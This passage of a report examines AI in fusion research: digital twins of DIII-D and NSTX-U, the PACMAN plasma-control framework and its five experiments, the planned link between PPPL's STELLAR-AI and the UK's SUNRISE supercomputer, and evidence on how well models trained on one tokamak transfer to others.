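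Once the twin matches the present plasma, physicists can try changes in software. For example, they might simulate raising the beam power by 10% to see whether the plasma would remain stable and the divertor would stay cool enough. If the results look good, they run the pulse, compare the result with the prediction, and use the comparison to improve the twin for the next attempt.

*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), a report covering many sciences, says that a digital twin is only as useful as its underlying simulations are reliable. It suggests using a twin's uncertainty to decide where to take more measurements, and predicts that researchers will have to design experiments with more sensors and adjustable controls. Adding these to NSTX-U is difficult because its main parts were designed years ago. However, the NSTX-U repair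 included new instruments to track stress and strain in the components, and their data would be useful for a twin of the structure.

### The twin of DIII-D

General Atomics and NVIDIA are further along with their twin of DIII-D. They built it in Omniverse, NVIDIA's software for 3D virtual models, and it combines engineering drawings, sensor data, physics simulations and their three surrogates.

The first surrogate stands in for EFIT, a code that calculates the shape of the magnetic surfaces from measurements. The second stands in for CAKE, which NVIDIA describes as a model of the plasma boundary. The third, for ION ORB, predicts where fast ions escaping the plasma deposit their heat. The partners want the 700 scientists who work with DIII-D to be able to test ideas without using the real machine.

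NVIDIA advertises the surrogates as turning "weeks to seconds". The comparison is with plasma simulations that take hours, days or weeks on the fastest supercomputers, and NVIDIA gives no separate timing for each model. The claim can't apply to every use of EFIT, because DIII-D's control system already uses a real-time version to update the plasma's shape in under a millisecond. That version is less detailed than a full analysis, but its speed means the surrogates probably save the most time on other calculations, such as following the paths of escaping ions.

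The twin's accuracy is also hard to judge. NVIDIA's announcement gives no error rates for the surrogates and doesn't compare any "what-if" prediction with what then happened in DIII-D. NVIDIA says the twin is synchronised with the tokamak, but not how often it updates or how far it lags behind. On control, NVIDIA claims only that the models "can potentially help" operators keep the plasma stable.

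The DIII-D twin shows that engineers can combine these pieces in one interactive system. Since both companies are partners in STELLAR-AI, PPPL may be able to reuse some of the software. PPPL would still need to retrain the surrogates, because NSTX-U has a different shape, magnets and sensors.

### AI control with PACMAN

Researchers at PPPL and Princeton have published much more detail about another system, PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), which controls the plasma during a pulse at DIII-D. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes its design and five experiments. The work later appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*.

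PACMAN has four stages. The first collects measurements and checks for obvious errors, such as a negative temperature or a reading that is too old. AI models then estimate what the plasma is doing or is about to do. Controllers turn these estimates into commands, and the last stage checks the commands against fixed limits before sending them to the systems that run the heating, gas and magnets.

Earlier AI controllers were mostly separate demonstrations, and each team had to build its own connections to the machine. In PACMAN, models cannot exchange data, so researchers can add or remove one without disturbing the rest. If two models need to communicate, the researchers treat them as a single model. Andy Rothstein said in gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) that building PACMAN and installing the first model took months, while installing the second took a couple of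 days.

The five experiments had different goals and ran at different speeds:

| Goal | What PACMAN adjusted | Time to run the model | Planned or actual cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target pressure and improve heat confinement | Neutral beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms | Under 10 ms |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
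| Control waves driven by fast particles | Neutral beams | 0.65 ms | About 5 ms |
| Control density and rotation | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms | 20 ms |

Rothstein's figure of about 20 milliseconds for a typical cycle is therefore in the middle of a wide range. Even the slowest controller could make 20 decisions a second, while Rothstein estimates that a very focused human operator needs seconds to respond.

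#### Avoiding a tearing mode

A tearing mode is an instability in which magnetic surfaces break and rejoin to form islands, which let heat escape and can lead to a disruption. A conventional controller acts to shrink an island only after detecting it, when the plasma may already have lost much of its performance.

PACMAN's model estimates the probability that a tearing mode will appear within a chosen time. DIII-D has six gyrotrons, which heat the plasma and drive current in it with microwaves. If the probability rises above 10%, the controller turns the first gyrotron's beam towards the surface where the tearing mode would form a magnetic island. Above 20%, it turns the second, and so on. The controller also smooths the probability over time, so that one bad reading doesn't make the mirrors that steer the beams swing back and forth.

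Hiro Farre Kaga, one of the two lead researchers, said the model predicted the tearing mode about 200 milliseconds ahead in one experiment, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). That allows at least 20 cycles at the planned speed, but the mirrors take about 100 milliseconds to have an effect, which is half of the warning time.

A longer warning would help, and *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, May 2026) reported reliable predictions more than 500 milliseconds before onset. The two figures may refer to different versions of the model or different plasmas. Judging either figure also requires knowing how often the model misses a tearing mode or gives a false alarm. Rothstein and colleagues give neither rate in the PACMAN paper, which focuses on the software and refers readers to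 separate papers for detailed results.

A controller's success is also harder to show when it acts early. If no tearing mode appears, the controller may have prevented it, or the plasma may have been stable anyway. The clearest test is to repeat the same pulse several times, sometimes with the controller on and sometimes with it off.

#### The other four experiments

In the pressure experiment, the AI set the heating commands itself. The researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on a simulator. One network assessed the plasma and selected which of three others would set the beams and microwaves. The team kept fixed safety limits on the commands, which was sensible because a simulator can't prepare a controller for everything a real plasma might do.

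The edge-burst experiment used a type of plasma that normally has no edge bursts but occasionally produces one. Physicists do not fully understand why, so they had no simple formula for predicting the bursts and instead trained a model on more than a decade of DIII-D experiments. The model's median warning time was about 100 milliseconds. PACMAN sent the prediction to a separate controller, which decided how to respond.

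For waves driven by fast particles, the researchers combined an AI detector with a very simple controller:

$$\Delta P=K(A_{\text{target}}-A_{\text{measured}})$$

Here $A$ is the wave strength according to the detector, $\Delta P$ is the change in beam power, and $K$ sets how strongly the controller reacts. If the waves are stronger than the target, $\Delta P$ is negative and the controller turns down the beams, which supply many of the fast particles. An operator can easily understand and adjust this rule, even though the detector is a neural network.

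The density and rotation experiment comes closest to a digital twin. PACMAN received an estimate of the plasma's profiles from another AI program, RTCAKENN, and compressed it into about ten numbers. It then searched for the best settings for the beams, microwaves and gas, using a simple model of how those numbers would respond. The compression took 4 milliseconds and the search up to 10. The researchers report accurate control of density and rotation across 33 points. A full twin would simulate far more of the machine, but it would not need to finish within 20 milliseconds.

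#### When PACMAN does nothing

If an essential measurement is missing, PACMAN does not run the models and controllers that depend on it. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, it sends neither and informs the operators. This protects the machine from many bad commands, but Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous. For example, a plasma close to a disruption may need a quick and orderly shutdown, which they suggest adding as a default response.

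PACMAN is also too slow for some plasmas, which can move up or down and hit the wall in less than a millisecond. The size of its neural networks is limited too, because DIII-D's control system runs PACMAN on CPUs, and the main tool for converting networks to run there can only handle files of up to about 3 megabytes. A large foundation model would be far too big, so researchers would have to train a much smaller model for the control room.

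### Whether PACMAN belongs to STELLAR-AI

No published source appears to connect PACMAN with STELLAR-AI. Rothstein and colleagues ran the five experiments before PPPL announced the platform, on another laboratory's tokamak and with that tokamak's control computers. The results are good evidence of PPPL's experience with AI control, but not of what STELLAR-AI can do.

STELLAR-AI and PACMAN could still be connected through NSTX-U. PACMAN's developers expect it to be easy to adapt to other tokamaks, and researchers plan to use NSTX-U to study AI control tools. In 2024, the NSTX-U team named RTCAKENN as a program it could bring over from DIII-D. PACMAN also divides control software into three levels, an approach engineers first introduced on NSTX, which may make the move simpler.

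STELLAR-AI could support plasma control indirectly, by retraining the models that the control system uses. In the experiment with fast-particle waves, operators could load new values into the neural network without rebuilding the control software. A cluster could therefore retrain a model overnight on the day's pulses for the team to load the next morning. PPPL has not announced such a plan, and NSTX-U would first have to produce enough pulses to train on.

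## The planned link with the United Kingdom's SUNRISE supercomputer

On September 14, 2026, PPPL and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), one of the partners PPPL named in January, signed a declaration in London about linking STELLAR-AI with SUNRISE, UKAEA's new supercomputer for fusion. Under the SUNRISE–STELLAR-AI Federation, researchers would train AI models on data from two spherical tokamaks, PPPL's NSTX-U and UKAEA's MAST Upgrade at Culham in Oxfordshire. MAST Upgrade is already producing data, while PPPL is repairing NSTX-U.

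### What the laboratories signed

The document is a Joint Declaration of Intent "to explore" the link, a weaker promise than some of the publicity suggested. The UK Atomic Energy Authority used the cautious wording in the text of its press release but wrote in the headline that the supercomputers were "to be linked". Britain's energy department, DESNZ, wrote in *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) that the agreement "will launch" a partnership. It published that release just after midnight, before anyone had signed. PPPL was more careful in its own release, which Targeted News Service carried, calling the federation "proposed" and writing that experts had made a plan.

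The September declaration builds on a broader memorandum of understanding, which the laboratories signed on June 25, according to UKAEA. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the memorandum covers staff exchanges, access to each other's research facilities, joint projects, measuring instruments for ITER and advanced computing. The declaration gave the computing work a name and specified two machines for it.

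After the signing, the laboratories discussed possible next steps, including digital twins of both tokamaks. They do not appear to have announced a budget, a start date or a further agreement since then.

### The SUNRISE computer

The British government is paying £45 million for SUNRISE. UKAEA owns it and the University of Cambridge operates it. UKAEA's *SUNRISE* lists 672 AMD MI355X GPUs and a separate cluster of Intel CPUs, which should be useful for older codes not adapted to GPUs. The computer draws 1.4 megawatts. UKAEA plans to use it for plasma turbulence, new materials and tritium breeding.

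UKAEA advertises a speed of up to 6.76 exaflops for SUNRISE, almost 200 times the 34.77 petaflops that TOP500 lists as its measured speed on a 64-bit test. The measured speed put SUNRISE in 67th place in June 2026. The advertised figure applies to 8-bit numbers, according to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear Fusion HPC*. These are less precise than 64-bit numbers and can take only 256 different values, far too few for most simulations.

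Both speeds matter to UKAEA. Rob Akers, its director of computing programmes, said in Computer Weekly's *Sunrise, a supercomputer for nuclear fusion research* that "we can't forego 64-bit precision", because precise simulations will supply the training data for the AI. A simulation also has to preserve certain physical quantities over time. A code like M3D-C1 can take more than a million steps to cover one second of plasma, so a small error at every step could add up and make the result meaningless.

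SUNRISE's theoretical peak speed is about 1.7 times that of Titan, which ran XGC's ITER simulation in 2017. If the code used both machines equally well, a run that took 90% of Titan for three days would take all of SUNRISE for about a day and a half. That is a big improvement on waiting for a share of a national machine but still too slow for routine use, so the physicists at Culham will need surrogates as much as those at Princeton do. UKAEA says SUNRISE will be the most powerful supercomputer dedicated to fusion, though it is less powerful than Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol.

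World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026) puts the cost of STELLAR-AI at \$13 million, compared with \$60.6 million for SUNRISE. At SUNRISE's overall price per GPU, \$13 million would buy about 140 GPUs. This estimate is crude because SUNRISE's price may include its CPUs and storage, and PPPL has not published what the \$13 million covers. But unless PPPL gets much more computing power per dollar, SUNRISE will be better for the largest training runs.

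#### Whether SUNRISE is running

SUNRISE's hardware was working by June 2026, since it had completed the TOP500 test. It is less clear when researchers could start using it. In March, the UK government's *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gave June as the target for operation, while Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* gave October. At a University of Cambridge event in June, UKAEA's interim chief executive, Tim Bestwick, was still describing what scientists "will" do with it. UKAEA does not appear to have announced that regular service has started, though some users may have gained access without an announcement.

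SUNRISE's location is uncertain, though this makes little difference to the planned link, which would cross the Atlantic either way. TOP500 lists SUNRISE at Culham, but AMD places the systems ranked 67th and 68th at the University of Cambridge. Cambridge operates the computer, so the hardware may well be there.

### How the federation would work

The partners want researchers to be able to share experimental data, train the same AI models on both computers and run each model on whichever suits it better. Shantenu Jha of PPPL said the goal was "to let models and experiments move freely between the two systems". A researcher might, for example, train a large model on SUNRISE, then use it at Princeton to analyse an NSTX-U pulse while the magnets cool.

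PPPL and UKAEA have not published a technical design for the link. They are unlikely to run the two computers as a single machine, because a signal would need more than 50 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return. A single XGC run split between the sites would work badly, and GPUs training one model together would spend much of their time waiting. It would be far easier to train a model at one site, copy it to the other and continue training there.

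PPPL and UKAEA probably mean something looser by "federation" than *federated learning*, because they talk about sharing the data itself. In federated learning, each organisation keeps its data and sends out only the changes that training makes to the model, as hospitals have tried with patient records.

Moving software between the sites could be harder than Jha's description suggests. SUNRISE has AMD GPUs, whereas NVIDIA is tuning STELLAR-AI's fusion codes for its own GPUs. The most common AI programs run on both brands, so a trained neural network should transfer without much trouble, but a simulation code closely tuned for one brand may need substantial work before it runs well on the other.

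UKAEA also plans to use SUNRISE to make its experimental records consistent and readable by computers. It wants language models to extract information from documents collected over many decades, and to combine this with measurements from MAST, the tokamak before MAST Upgrade. Old logbooks could be helpful if they record, for instance, which sensor was broken on a particular day.

### Why one tokamak is not enough

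An AI model trained on data from one tokamak can learn patterns specific to that machine without learning much general physics. For example, if heating power and density always rose together in the training data, the model could not separate their effects on the plasma. The positions of the magnets and walls also change little in data from a single machine, so the model cannot learn their effects.

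*The Fusion Equilibrium Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to work out the shape of a plasma's magnetic field without magnetic sensors. In a pilot, researchers tried a simple transfer between DIII-D and MAST by matching up the coils of the two machines. The similarity between the predicted and correct maps of the field fell from 0.83 to 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match. The coils were bound to be hard to match because DIII-D is a conventional tokamak with 18 shaping coils, while MAST is a spherical one with ten coils and a much thinner central column.

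#### A test of shape

*Towards Data-Efficient Cross-Device Generalization of Grad-Shafranov Equilibria via Transfer Learning Neural Operator* (2026) examines more closely how much the shape matters. The researchers trained neural networks to solve the Grad–Shafranov equation, which describes a tokamak plasma whose pressure and magnetic forces are in balance:

$$R\frac{\partial}{\partial R}\left(\frac{1}{R}\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial R}\right)+\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial Z^2}=-\mu_0R^2\frac{dp}{d\psi}-F\frac{dF}{d\psi}$$

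This is the force-balance equation that stellarator designers solve, simplified for a machine that looks the same all the way around. The unknown $\psi$ is constant on each magnetic surface, so a map of $\psi$ shows the shape of the plasma. $R$ is the distance from the machine's axis, $Z$ is the height and $p$ is the pressure. $F$ is $R$ times the part of the magnetic field that runs the long way around the machine.

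The researchers trained a network on one machine's shape and then tested it on another that it had never seen. They measured the size of the error relative to the correct answer:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\lVert\hat{\psi}-\psi\rVert}{\lVert\psi\rVert}$$

Here $\hat{\psi}$ is the network's prediction. Some of the results for one type of network were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| NSTX | Spheromak, a compact and nearly spherical device | 29.72% |
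| NSTX | D3D-ITER, a conventional tokamak shape | 282.12% |
| NSTX | KSTAR, a conventional tokamak | 372.25% |
| ITER | D3D-ITER | 29.26% |

On KSTAR, the NSTX network's error was far above the 100% that a network would get by answering zero everywhere. It did much better on the spheromak, whose proportions are closer to those of NSTX, which supports pairing NSTX-U with another spherical tokamak. Still, an error of 30% is far too large for most purposes, and the researchers conclude that training on a single shape is unreliable. They got better results by training on several machines together.

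The test is also easier than the federation's task because the Grad–Shafranov equation is the same for every tokamak and a conventional code can solve it accurately. The researchers therefore always had a correct answer for comparison. Turbulence and disruptions are much harder to calculate, and real measurements contain noise and faulty readings. No direct test of a model trained on NSTX and applied to MAST, or the reverse, appears to have been published.

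#### Adding data from the second machine

Another study shows how much it helps to have examples from the machine of interest. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) concerns plasmas that drift up or down towards the wall. The motion creates electric currents in the wall, which push back and slow the plasma until they die away. The researchers therefore multiply the growth rate of the instability, $\gamma$, by the time that these currents last, $\tau_w$:

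$$\gamma^*=\gamma\,\tau_w$$

The result has no units, which makes different machines easier to compare. The wall time is about 15 milliseconds in Alcator C-Mod and 8 in SPARC. If $\gamma^*$ is 3 in both, the instability grows at a rate of 200 per second in C-Mod and 375 per second in SPARC.

Such rescaling cannot account for the differences between the two machines' walls and coils. A network trained only on C-Mod achieved an $R^2$ of 0.78 on a set of SPARC cases, compared with 0.94 for a network trained on both machines. The C-Mod-only network's average error was 2.3 times as large.

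That is encouraging for the federation's goal of predicting plasmas in MAST Upgrade and NSTX-U, since it can train models on data from both. It is less encouraging for designing a new power plant, which has no measurements to train on. The federation's models would face the same problem as the network trained only on C-Mod, though they would have data from two machines instead of one.

### What each tokamak can supply now

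UKAEA says MAST Upgrade has completed its fifth series of experiments, which included a record plasma. Until NSTX-U restarts, which PPPL expects in 2027, Princeton can offer only data from the short 2016 run and from the original NSTX.

If nearly all the recent pulses come from MAST Upgrade, a model trained on data from both tokamaks can get a good average score while performing poorly on NSTX-U. Researchers will therefore need to report the accuracy for each tokamak separately. They can give the rarer NSTX-U data more weight in training, but this also amplifies the effect of any faulty measurements in those data.

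MAST Upgrade is also changing, with the addition of a new microwave heating system. A photograph in UKAEA's *US-UK fusion agreement builds on King’s Address to Congress* shows staff from both laboratories looking at two gyrotrons for the system. Data from earlier pulses will contain no examples of the system at work, so models trained only on those pulses might benefit from data from other tokamaks with gyrotrons, such as DIII-D.

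UKAEA, IBM and the Hartree Centre, a British computing centre, have released TokaMind, an open foundation model trained on data from MAST. According to IBM Research, it combines signals that sensors record at different rates to model how the plasma responds to the machine's settings. The federation's long-term goal is a shared foundation model for spherical tokamaks and eventually for other tokamaks. TokaMind is a step towards that goal, but it covers only one machine, and the partners have not announced plans to build on it.

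NSTX-U's restart will offer an unusually fair test of joint training. Researchers could train a model on MAST Upgrade data and the old Princeton data, publish its predictions for the first new pulses, and compare them with those of a model trained on the Princeton data alone. If adding the British data did not improve the predictions, the case for sharing them would be much weaker.

### STEP and STAR

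The partners hope the federation will help with two future machines. STEP, the Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production, is Britain's planned prototype power plant. STAR, the Spherical Tokamak Advanced Reactor, is a PPPL concept for a compact plant. Both would have the same general shape as MAST Upgrade and NSTX-U.

However, a power plant would operate in conditions that neither of today's machines can reach. Akers said the partners would use simulations to "fill the gaps" and extend the data into new conditions. This is necessary, but it makes the AI depend on the simulations where they are hardest to check. For example, XGC predicted a wide exhaust strip for ITER that an AI model trained only on measurements from existing tokamaks would probably have missed. Training the model on XGC's results as well would have added the strip, but it would also have passed on any errors in the code.

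The schedule may be an even bigger problem for STEP. Britain aims to complete the plant in 2040, according to S&P Global (2026), but important design choices come much earlier. Nuclear Engineering International reported that UKAEA's strategy includes helping its subsidiary UK Fusion Energy complete a detailed design by 2030. If PPPL finishes the STELLAR-AI upgrade in mid-2029, the federation will have little time to influence that design, though SUNRISE could start sooner with British data and simulations. Joint models may then be more useful for deciding how to operate STEP, or for designing STAR, than for choosing the shape of STEP's plasma and magnets.
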